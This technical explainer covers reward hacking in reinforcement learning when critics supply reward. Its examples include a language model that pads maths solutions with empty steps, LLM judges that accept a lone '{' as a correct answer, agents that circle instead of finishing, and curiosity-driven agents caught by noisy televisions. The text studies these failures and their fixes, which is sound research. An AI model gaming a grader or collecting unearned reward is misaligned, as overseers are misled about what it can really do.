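# Agents that exploit positive rewards from learned and language-model critics

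## What does it mean for an agent to collect a critic's approval instead of doing its task?

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on maths problems. They rewarded it for correct answers and for each step of working that a second model graded well. The language model learned to add empty steps, because each one added to its reward.

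Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A few lines of code can compute the reward for a board game or an arithmetic problem. For many other tasks, nobody knows how to write that code, or its reward comes too rarely to learn from, so researchers use a trained model to score the agent. The agent may then earn steadily higher scores from the model without getting any better at the task.

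### Policy, return and reward

An agent acts in steps. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses. An episode is one complete attempt, such as a single game or a robot's single try at opening a door, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards usually weighted less:

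return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 200 steps away counts for about 13% of its original value. With γ = 0 the agent values only the immediate reward, and with γ = 1 it values a reward the same whenever it arrives.

All of this carries over to language models. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define the state as the prompt plus the text written so far, an action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), the policy as the language model, and an episode as one full response. Nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1, so a response's return is the sum of its rewards, and length doesn't reduce it unless the designers add a penalty.

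The task reward marks real completion of the task, for example with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It often arrives only at the end, and an agent that never reaches the end learns nothing from it. Designers therefore add shaping rewards, which are extra rewards given along the way to guide learning. Yang and colleagues warn that each added reward gives the policy something else to exploit.

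### How training reinforces whatever earned reward

Most of these systems learn by a policy-gradient method. The policy acts, and the algorithm adjusts the network to make actions followed by high returns more probable. In practice, the algorithm first subtracts a baseline from the return. The baseline is roughly the return expected from that state, and the difference is the action's advantage. A positive advantage raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it. Training can only reinforce actions the policy happens to try. The update uses only the size of the reward, so a point for fooling the grader has the same effect as a point for solving the problem.

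The variant now common for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It works as follows.

1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*).
2. A reward model or a rule scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage of every token in that answer.

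Suppose that one answer in a group of eight earns 1 and the others earn 0. The average is 0.125, the standard deviation is about 0.35, and the successful answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If six of the eight had earned 1, each success would get only about 0.5. So a rare success moves the policy more than a common one, even when it is a wrong answer that the grader accepted. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that when all the answers score alike, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, however many of the answers were wrong. Inflating every answer's score by the same amount therefore does no harm under GRPO, and the harm comes from inflating some scores more than others.

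GRPO can also use scores for individual steps. In this version, *DeepSeekMath* normalises each step's score against all the step scores in the group, then credits each token with the sum of the normalised scores from that token to the end of the answer. A token's credit therefore depends on the number of steps as well as their quality.

Many training runs include a KL penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model that training started from. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. *DeepSeekMath* describes the penalty as the standard way to limit over-optimisation of a reward model. In its simplest form, the penalty for a response is a coefficient β times the natural logarithm of how many times likelier training has made that response. For a response that has become a thousand times likelier, the penalty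 is about 6.9β. That is 0.28 at the β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, which is noticeable beside a reward of 1, but only 0.007 at the β of 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model. The comparison with the reward is rough, because GRPO applies the penalty in its loss function and not in the reward, but it gives an idea of how weak the penalty can be. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, and *AgentMath* (2025) dropped the penalty to allow more exploration. The penalty applies to all drift, including drift toward better answers.

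### The kinds of critic

Here, a critic is any learned evaluator whose score serves as reward. The word has an older meaning in reinforcement learning. In actor-critic algorithms such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the critic is a value network, which predicts the return from a given state. That prediction is used as a baseline, and the network doesn't supply any reward. GRPO has no value network, so researchers can call a GRPO run "critic-free" even when a language model supplies all of its reward.

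Critics in the reward-giving sense differ mostly in what they learn from:

- A novelty detector learns from the agent's own observations. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, train one network to predict the output of another whose random weights never change. The prediction error is the reward, and it shrinks as an observation becomes familiar.
- A model of a trainer's approval learns from a person who watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval as it acts. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, spread each signal over the last few actions, to allow for the person's reaction time, and fit a model that predicts the signal from the state and the action.
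- An imitation discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's. In the standard set-up, which Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, describe, the agent earns reward for actions that the classifier mistakes for the expert's.
- A preference model learns from comparisons. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the researchers fitted a network to their choices. For language models, people or other models compare pairs of responses.
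- A process reward model (PRM) learns from worked solutions in which each step carries a label, right or wrong. Human annotators supply the labels, or software derives them, for instance by checking how often continuations from that step reach the correct answer.
- An LLM judge is a large language model that grades another model's output. Often it needs only a prompt with the question, the response and a reference answer or a list of criteria, though some developers also train one specially for grading.
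- A vision-language scorer learns from images paired with text until it can rate how well a picture fits a description. The reward is then the fit between what the agent's camera shows and a written goal.

### Repeated approval and mistaken approval

Each of these scores is a proxy for what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as training that systematically shifts a policy toward outputs that maximise the proxy but do worse on the true objective. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly treats an LLM judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, with hacking occurring when training raises the bias instead of the quality.

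These definitions cover two different failures. One is repeated approval, where the agent collects reward again and again for behaviour that deserved it at most once. The other is mistaken approval, where the agent collects reward for behaviour that never deserved any because the critic produced a false positive.

The best-known example of an agent repeating actions for reward involves no learned critic. In a boat-racing game that Yang and colleagues recall, the agent earned points for picking up items as well as for winning, and it circled a small area collecting the same items without ever finishing the race. Even an accurate critic would not prevent this kind of behavior. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers an "oracle" discriminator, which gives a fixed positive reward whenever the agent does exactly what the expert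 would do in that state, and nothing otherwise. This critic makes no errors, but the agent can still have reason to turn back and repeat a correct action, because doing so adds the same reward to its total again.

When a critic approves an answer by mistake, the whole problem is the critic's inaccuracy. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, submitted a lone opening brace, "{", to several LLM judges as the answer to each of 471 maths problems. One judge, a model fine-tuned to verify answers, accepted it as correct on 63% of them. Another judge accepted each of the audit's 14 kinds of degenerate answer on at most 0.4% of the problems. The judge gives only one verdict per answer, and a judge that got that verdict right would remove the incentive to submit such answers.

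One way to sort a new case is to ask whether a careful person in the critic's place would have approved the behaviour the first time. If so, and the trouble starts only when the agent does it again, the approval is repeated. If not, the approval is mistaken. Some cases contain both. The padding that Gao and colleagues found included correct but unnecessary steps, which a grader of correctness can correctly approve, and steps consisting of a single word or an emoji, which make no claim that could be correct. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists meaningless repetition and correct final answers reached through faulty logic among the common hacks of reasoning models. When the logic is faulty but the answer is correct, the answer deserves its reward, but a critic that also rewards the reasoning is mistaken.

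### The critic as supplement and as whole reward

It matters just as much what other reward the agent receives. Gao and colleagues write their training objective in a form that fits many systems:

objective = α × (sum of the critic's scores) + task reward − KL penalty

Here the critic supplements the task reward, and the weight α sets how much it counts. The task reward still separates success from failure, and the designers can lower α, cap the critic's total, or make its rewards cancel out over an episode. But having a task reward does not by itself prevent the agent from exploiting the critic. In the maths case, a correct answer received a reward of 1 regardless of the solution's length, while the sum of step scores grew with every step.

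In other systems the critic supplies the whole reward. This is usual for imitation discriminators and for preference models that score open-ended writing, where no rule can check the result. Knox and Stone studied agents whose only feedback came from a human trainer. They distinguish the learning objective, which the agent maximises, from the task objective, which the trainer has in mind, and report many agents that did well on the first but poorly on the second. Lyu and colleagues trained a policy with an LLM judge as the only reward and no KL penalty. A rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct, but its results never entered the reward, so a correct answer and one the judge wrongly accepted earned the same reward.

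In *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers used rule-based rewards for maths, code and logic. They avoided learned reward models for these tasks, whether for scoring final answers or individual solution steps, because they had seen such models lead to reward hacking in large training runs. They had no such rules for general requests, so they scored helpfulness with a preference model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses that another language model had compared. They used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because they had found that more steps with it may lead to reward hacking.

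Which fix can work depends on these two distinctions. Four fixes are common. A time penalty subtracts a fixed amount at every step. Clipping caps each reward at a chosen value. Negative-only shaping lets the critic subtract reward but never add it. Potential-based shaping rewards the change in a score from one state to the next, so going back loses about as much reward as going forward earned. All four change how rewards accumulate over an episode, so they can help when the harm comes from repeated approval, but they do not change what the critic approves. If a judge accepts "{" as a correct answer worth 1, capping rewards at 1 has no effect, and a per-token penalty favors the brace even more because any worked solution is longer. Potential-based shaping guarantees that the best policy under the task reward remains the best after the critic's rewards are added, but this doesn't help when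 the critic is the only source of reward, because there is no task reward to preserve.

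## Why can approval for every good step make an agent avoid finishing?

Reaching the goal usually ends the episode, so the agent stops receiving reward from the critic for good steps. An agent that avoids the goal keeps receiving it. If this future reward is worth more than the reward for finishing, the policy with the highest return never finishes, and a better learning algorithm finds that policy more reliably.

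### A goal five steps away

Suppose an agent stands in a looped corridor, five steps from a goal. Reaching the goal gives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. A critic evaluates each step separately and gives a reward of 0.1 if the step is sensible, such as moving along the corridor without hitting a wall. The critic keeps no record of where the agent has been, so a step on the tenth lap gets the same reward as it did on the first. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

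An agent that walks straight to the goal collects five payments of 0.1 and, on the fifth step, the task reward:

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴) + 0.99⁴ × 1 ≈ 0.49 + 0.96 = 1.45

An agent that circles forever collects 0.1 at every step. With γ = 0.99, the sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so circling forever returns 0.1 × 100 = 10. Circling can beat finishing even if it eventually stops, because the first 100 steps return about 6.3.

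To get the general condition, write r for the critic's payment per step, G for the task reward and n for the number of steps to the goal. Finishing returns

r(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ⁻¹G

and circling returns r/(1 − γ). Both agents earn r on each of the first n steps, so those payments cancel. That leaves the task reward, which one agent receives at step n, against all the payments that the other receives from step n + 1 onwards. Seen from step n, those later payments are worth rγ/(1 − γ). Circling therefore wins whenever

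G < rγ/(1 − γ)

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 9.9, far more than the task reward of 1. The condition doesn't depend on the distance n, so starting the agent closer to the goal doesn't help. Even one step away, turning back has a return of 10, while finishing has a return of 1.1. The designers could raise the task reward above 9.9 or cut the critic's reward to about a hundredth of the task reward, though a critic reward that small may no longer guide the agent much.

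The discount factor matters a great deal, as the same example shows at other values of γ:

| Discount factor γ | Return from finishing | Return from circling forever | Task reward needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 1.27 | 2.00 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 1.45 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 0.999 | 1.50 | 100 | 99.9 |
| 1 | 1.50 | unlimited | no finite reward is enough |

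Finishing earns more than circling when γ is below G/(G + r), about 0.91 here. But a low γ also makes a distant goal hard to learn about. At γ = 0.9, the advantage of finishing is 0.07 from five steps away but only about 0.0006 from 50 steps away, which a learning algorithm working from noisy samples would hardly detect.

A time limit also reduces the return from circling. With γ back at 0.99, circling until the limit returns less than walking straight to the goal if the limit is 15 steps or fewer, and more if it is 16 or more. But if the agent can tell how much time is left, it can circle first and step onto the goal on the last step, which returns about 2.3 under a 15-step limit and 6.7 under a 100-step limit. A shorter limit reduces the gain from delaying but doesn't eliminate it, because each step of delay adds to the return as long as the task reward is below 9.9.

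Researchers first met the problem with rewards they had written by hand. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away (quoted in Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021, *Policy invariant explicit shaping*). It rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because each lap brought reward on the way towards the goal and no penalty on the way back. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a similar case, in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced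 some well-known bugs of this kind to shaping rewards that were not potential-based.

### Approval from human trainers

The first evidence with learned critics came from experiments in which people taught agents by pressing keys for reward and punishment. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone were the first to point out that researchers in this field discounted future reward far more heavily than usual. When a programmer writes the reward function, the discount factor γ is rarely below 0.9. Projects with human trainers had mostly used values between 0.7 and 0.9, and Knox and Stone's own earlier system, TAMER, used 0. One project did use 0.99, but its agent took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its value.

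Knox and Stone's explanation starts from the fact that people tend to reward agents more than they punish them. In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 people gave reward more often than punishment during the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst. Knox and Stone also checked 46 trainers from previous TAMER studies and found that, over a whole session, 45 gave more reward than punishment and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of these trainers gave more reward than punishment even though their Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game.

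In many tasks, an agent can return to an earlier state and repeat the same actions. Because trainers are generous with reward, at least one such circuit is likely to earn more reward than punishment on each lap. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem. With a discount factor of γ = 1, repeating the circuit forever has an infinite return, which no finite reward for reaching the goal can match. At γ = 0.99, a circuit that averages 0.5 per step is worth about 50. The trainer would have to make the route to the goal worth more than that, and most trainers don't know they need to.

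Knox and Stone tested the idea in two experiments in which the agent's reward came from a model fitted to the trainer's key presses. They began with recordings of 19 people who had trained an agent in mountain car, a standard task in which a simulated car must accelerate back and forth between two slopes to reach the top of a hill. They fitted one reward model to each recording, froze it, and had an agent learn from it for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors. An episode ended at the hilltop or after 400 steps.

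At γ = 1, the car ran out of time in every one of the last 500 episodes under all 19 models, which is the worst possible result. At γ = 0.99, the same happened under 18 of the 19. Yet under every model the agent collected more predicted approval per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The researchers watched the agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and each repeated roughly the same circuit until time ran out. At γ = 1, the agents performed well at first, for a period that varied from model to model, before their performance collapsed.

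The weakness of this design is that the 19 people had been training an agent that valued only immediate reward, and they might have responded differently to one that planned ahead. The other experiment removed this mismatch by letting people train agents live at different discount factors. Recruits from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, had to teach a robot to find water as fast as possible in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest path to the goal took 19 moves. They pressed one key to give +1 and another to give −1. The robot moved every 0.8 seconds and updated its plan for the whole grid about 40 times between moves. It therefore acted almost optimally under its current model of the trainer's approval, so if it failed to reach the goal, the likely cause was the objective rather than poor planning.

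After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, with 7 to 10 at each of five discount factors (γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1). A session ended after the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. Success fell steadily as γ rose. The share of agents that reached the goal all five times was significantly higher at γ = 0 than at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) or γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), but not significantly higher than at γ = 0.7. At each discount factor, Knox and Stone found a threshold in the trainers' ratios of reward to punishment. Agents whose trainers were above it never reached the goal, and all the others reached it at least once. The threshold fell as γ rose, so at a high γ only the harsher trainers succeeded. Some trainers seem to have worked this out. One, whose agent had a γ of 0.9, reported that it hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

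Knox and Stone then searched the 42 fitted reward models for positive circuits and found at least one in 35 of them, or 83.3%. (Their later papers give 86.6% and 66.7% for the same result, but 35 of 42 is 83.3%. In the original experiment, 66.7% is the share of trainers who gave more reward than punishment.) Even half of the trainers who mostly punished had created a positive circuit. The 83.3% measures how common the hazard was, not how many robots went in circles during training, because a circuit that would trap an agent at γ = 1 has no effect on one at γ = 0.

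Repeated approval of good moves probably doesn't explain all of these circuits. A trainer may also praise poor moves to encourage a struggling robot, and the fitted model spreads each signal a little to neighbouring cells. The experiments don't separate these causes. They do show that ordinary feedback, from people who sincerely wanted the robot to reach the goal, usually adds up to a reward under which an agent that values the future enough should avoid the goal.

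### Immediate reward, or a task that never ends

One remedy is to set γ to 0, so that the agent values only the immediate reward. A loop then has no accumulated value, and the agent picks the action that the model of approval rates highest. Knox and Stone recommend this for practical applications. But it leaves the trainer to micromanage the agent, because approval indicates which move to make but not where the moves are supposed to lead. In the corridor example, at γ = 0, every sensible step earns 0.1 whether it leads towards the goal or round the loop, and the task reward affects the choice only on the last step. Myopia works if the critic gives its highest score to the right action in every state, but it doesn't help if the critic approves any reasonable move.

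The other remedy keeps a high γ and changes what happens at the goal. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone made the task continuing, so reaching the goal put the robot back at the start instead of ending the episode. Later rewards still counted towards the return of the actions that had brought it there, so reaching the goal no longer meant losing all future approval. In the corridor, an agent that goes back to the start each time it arrives collects the same 0.1 per step forever as the circling agent, plus 1 every five steps. Its return is about 29.6, against 10 for circling. More generally, adding the same constant to every reward in a continuing task raises the return of every policy equally, so a uniformly generous critic doesn't change which policy is best.

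Knox and Stone repeated the grid-world experiment in this form, with between 20 and 23 trainers at each discount factor after exclusions. Success was now about the same at every γ below 1, and γ = 0.99 had the highest share of agents that reached the goal all five times. Among fully successful trainers at γ below 1, generosity no longer varied with the discount factor. The successful agents at γ = 0.99 had also learned more than a single route. When Knox and Stone started them from each of ten cells off the best path, 18 of the 19 reached the goal every time. When an obstacle blocked the usual path, 9 of the 19 got around it, compared with one agent at γ = 0.9, one at γ = 1, and none below 0.9. The agents may have seen different parts of the grid during training, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

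Making the task continuing stops the agent from losing future rewards when it finishes, but doesn't give it a reason to finish. Without the task reward, the agent in the corridor earns 0.1 per step whether it circles or keeps returning to the goal, so both policies have a return of 10. The trainers in the experiment could create a preference for finishing by giving extra reward near the goal or punishing detours, but a critic that rewards every sensible step equally does not.

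The remedy also worked much less well when the agent couldn't plan over the whole grid. An agent can update every cell 40 times a move when there are 30 cells, but not when a task has millions of states, so most algorithms for such tasks mainly update states near the agent's current position. Knox and Stone tested an agent that planned this way, by simulating 40-step paths from its current cell. In the continuing task, it took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, against 70 for the agent that updated every cell. They suspect that the mostly positive approval was again the cause. Because all values started at zero, approval made the places the agent had visited look better than those it hadn't, so it stayed nearby and never reached the cells where the trainer could have shown it something better. With this kind of planning, Knox and Stone found no significant difference in success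 between the continuing and episodic tasks.

In mountain car, making the task continuing improved performance with the same 19 reward models at every γ from 0.3 upwards, and saved about 153 steps per episode at γ = 0.99. But performance still fell steadily as γ rose above 0.7, and was especially poor above 0.9.

Knox and Stone also added a pit to the grid, closer to the start than the goal was. In the episodic version, falling in ended the episode. Punishing every step would therefore no longer make the agent hurry to the goal, because the quickest way to end the punishment was to jump into the pit. Full planning on the continuing task again gave the best results. Among the episodic agents, the one with weaker, local planning was significantly more likely to reach the goal ten times than the one that planned over the whole grid. Knox and Stone attribute this to the weaker planner being less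 likely to find the positive circuits. If they are right, a more capable agent can do worse at a task when its objective is wrong.

### Feedback as a comment on the current policy

Both remedies still treat the trainer's feedback as a reward for the agent to maximise. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue that this causes "positive reward cycles". On their view, the trainer's feedback is a comment on the agent's behaviour, and it depends on how the agent has been behaving up to then. If so, no fixed function of state and action can represent the feedback, because the same action in the same state will earn praise at one time and a scolding at another.

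They tested this with a virtual dog that had to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Participants, again from Mechanical Turk, learned beforehand that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 for a mild electric shock and 50 for praise and treats. The dogs were scripted to perform at their stated level for two episodes and then all take the long but safe route in the third.

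The first step of that third episode was identical for everyone. People whose dog had been bad gave that step an average of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. On average, people rewarded the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and punished it otherwise. The task was small, and telling participants about the dog's ability in advance may have strengthened the effect. But the change of sign is hard to reconcile with a fixed reward for each action.

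MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback behaves more like an action's advantage, its return minus the return expected from that state. As the agent comes to choose the action every time, the two returns become equal and the advantage falls to zero. A trainer who gives feedback this way will praise an action while the agent is learning it and then stop. In the corridor, an agent that already took every step of the loop consistently would earn no more praise for repeating it.

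Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore makes recent actions more probable after praise and less probable after punishment, in proportion to the size of the feedback. It never adds up the approval it expects in future. If the feedback matches the advantage, the method converges to a local optimum of the expected return. In a demonstration on a small wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned three of the five and tended to forget what it had learned earlier. The evidence is thin because the only trainer was a co-author who deliberately used the strategies COACH can exploit.

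The argument is persuasive for a live trainer who can see what the agent now does and adjust the feedback. It applies less well to the learned critics that have largely replaced such trainers. A frozen network that takes only a state and an action as input gives the same score on the thousandth visit as on the first, even if the people who supplied its training data would have changed theirs. The frozen models in the mountain-car experiment were critics of this kind. If feedback does depend on the agent's current policy, fitting such a model to it turns a temporary judgment into a reward the agent can keep collecting.

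### When the critic compares the agent with an expert

Imitation learning has the same problem, even without a human trainer. In Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning, or GAIL, the discriminator estimates the probability D that each action came from the expert. A common choice of reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative because D lies between 0 and 1. With natural logarithms, an action with a 50% chance of being the expert's gets a reward of 0.69. Even an action with a 10% chance gets 0.105, about the same as the critic in the corridor gives for a sensible step. The agent therefore receives some reward at almost every step until the episode ends, and by default nothing afterward.

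Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Suppose the agent instead goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The discriminator has never seen the expert step back, so the backward step earns almost no reward, but the agent collects the reward for the first move twice. The detour therefore has a higher discounted return than the expert's path whenever the reward for the first move is more than (1 − γ²)/γ times the reward for the final move, which is about 2% at a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

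The actual ratio is much higher than that, even if the discriminator has been trained to optimality against this agent. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's actions and half of the agent's, so D is 1/2. The final move makes up half of the expert's actions but only a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3. These give rewards of 0.69 and 1.10, a ratio of 63%, so the detour earns clearly more total reward than the direct path.

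For the error-free "oracle" discriminator, which pays a fixed R for each expert action and nothing for any other, *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* derives the discount factor at which looping starts to win. Suppose the agent follows the expert until one step before the end. It can take the last step, collect R and finish. Or it can make a wrong move for nothing, correct it for R, and go on alternating forever. Seen from that point, alternating returns

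γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

Looping is worth at least R when γ ≥ 1 − γ², which means γ is about 0.618 or more. At γ = 0.99, looping is worth almost 50 times as much as the last step. If the critic in the corridor approved only every other step of a loop like this one, a task reward of 1 would still be too small to make finishing worthwhile. The task reward needed would fall from 9.9 to about 4.9.

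In the same paper, GAIL agents trained on five small grid-world tasks, such as crossing an empty room to a goal, fetching a key to unlock a door, or getting past lava. With the reward −log(1 − D), agents succeeded in 3% of attempts in the empty room and in none on the other four tasks, and their episodes ran to the time limit. The tasks were learnable, since agents succeeded in 83% to 100% of attempts with the reward log D, which is always negative and has its own bias towards ending episodes early. In a further test, the discriminator received no training, so every step earned the same reward of 0.69, and agents failed every attempt on all five tasks. A reward that is positive at every step gives the agent an incentive to stay in the episode even before the critic has learned to tell good actions from bad.

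The incentive to prolong an episode helps on some benchmarks. In a simulated hopping task, for example, the episode ends when the robot gets into a bad pose, so doing well depends largely on keeping the episode going. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that the reward −log(1 − D) has worked well in such environments, and that this makes good scores hard to interpret. An agent can often succeed there as long as its reward is positive, even if the discriminator has learned little about the expert.

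## What do agents do when the critic rewards novelty?

A frozen critic gives the same reward for the tenth lap of a loop as for the first. A novelty bonus should shrink toward zero, because a place becomes less novel with each visit. In one simple version, the bonus for the nth visit to a state is 1/n. After 100 visits, the discounted sum of all later bonuses from that state is less than 1 at a discount factor of γ = 0.99, even if the agent never leaves. A nearby task reward of 1 is then worth more than staying.

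Visit counts measure novelty only if states repeat exactly, which camera images and game screens rarely do. Researchers therefore train a network on the agent's experience and use its prediction error as a measure of novelty.

### Two bonuses built from prediction error

One kind of bonus rewards the agent when its actions have surprising consequences. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used this kind of bonus in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*.

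1. An embedding network turns each observation x into a shorter list of numbers φ(x), called its features.
2. A dynamics model f takes the current observation and action and predicts the features of the next observation.
3. The agent receives the squared error of that prediction:

   bonus = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

4. The dynamics model trains on what actually happened, so a similar transition should earn less next time.

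Random network distillation (RND), the novelty detector described earlier, doesn't predict the future at all. Its bonus is the predictor network P's error in copying the fixed random network T:

bonus = ‖P(x) − T(x)‖²

Burda and colleagues tested whether this error falls with familiarity by training a predictor on images of handwritten digits. Most of the images were zeros, which stood in for familiar states, and the rest were of one other digit. The predictor's error on new images of that other digit was smaller when it had trained on more examples of it.

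The dynamics bonus stops fading when the outcome is random. Suppose the next observation is a coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1. The best possible prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 on every flip. More training doesn't lower this error, because it can remove the model's own mistakes but not the variance of the outcome. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.25 per step forever gives a discounted return of 25, so the coin has the same effect as a loop under a frozen critic.

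A prediction can fail because the input is unfamiliar, because the outcome is random, because the model lacks information or capacity, or because training didn't find the best model available. Only error from unfamiliarity indicates novelty. RND avoids errors from randomness and from missing information or capacity, because the target T(x) is always the same for a given x and the designers can choose a predictor network that can reproduce it.

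### The television in the maze

Researchers had long used a television showing static as a thought experiment about curious agents. Burda and colleagues built a simulated version in their large-scale study. They started with a maze of nine rooms, in which the agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It began in the room farthest from the goal and received a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal, but agents that also received a dynamics bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

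The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action, which switched to a random channel. They tested two kinds of features:

- Random features come from an embedding network that never trains. Nothing in them separates the television from the rest of the view.
- Inverse-dynamics features come from a network that learns to work out which action the agent took from the observations before and after it. They should keep what the agent can control and drop irrelevant noise. But the remote control puts the television under the agent's control, so this filter no longer excludes it.

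The television drastically slowed learning with both kinds, but some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

Rewarding the agent for changing the channel is mistaken approval. A random picture contains no information about the maze, so a careful person would not have rewarded even the first change as exploration.

Agents also find sources of noise that experimenters did not add. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms and whose rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Burda and colleagues used a standard setting in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent with a dynamics bonus kept moving back and forth between two rooms because it could never predict which room the next step would leave it in. Its final average score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus and 8,152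 for one with RND. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) reports that in a different set of 3D mazes, an agent with a dynamics bonus learned to keep firing its weapon, which changed the picture in front of it.

Noise can even raise the game score, so the score alone can suggest that a novelty bonus is working when the agent is exploring less. In the game Bank Heist, a getaway car robs banks in a maze, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves and re-enters. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) found that a curious agent kept leaving and re-entering while dropping dynamite. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so the agent's score rose while it explored less and less of the maze.

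RND is vulnerable to the noisy-television problem, although OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, described it as immune. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the game screen with random photographs, and it disrupted RND as well. They suggest that RND can escape a television with few pictures but not one with many. A predictor can learn a handful of pictures, after which they bring little reward, but a large supply keeps producing unfamiliar ones. RND rewards the agent for seeing these pictures because they are new, even though seeing them isn't useful exploration.

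### Dancing with skulls

RND agents have a different habit, which Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". Once an agent in Montezuma's Revenge had collected all the task rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers saw similar behaviour in the game Pitfall! too.

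Burda and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the dance. Dangerous states are hard to reach, so they may be rarer in the agent's past experience than safe ones. The predictor would then have had less practice on them, so they would still earn a larger bonus. The evidence comes from watching the agents play. Burda and colleagues did not report how much bonus the dance earned or test what happened without it.

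Two design choices by Burda and colleagues may also contribute. They let the novelty return continue after "game over", much as Knox and Stone let approval continue after the goal. This helped the agents explore more rooms, but it also means that an agent that dies loses only the time it needs to get back to somewhere interesting. They also divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much novelty returns varied. As bonuses shrink, this scaling can keep the remaining ones large enough to influence the agent.

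Rewarding the agent for jumping over the skull is closer to repeated approval than to mistaken approval. Getting past a skull for the first time is real progress, since it can open the way to new rooms, and a careful person would reward it. But the agent still gets a bonus for the hundredth jump. Unlike the dynamics bonus for watching a television, this bonus should keep falling as the predictor sees more jumps. The harm is also milder, because the agent starts dancing after it has collected the rewards it knows how to get, so it mainly loses the chance to find others.

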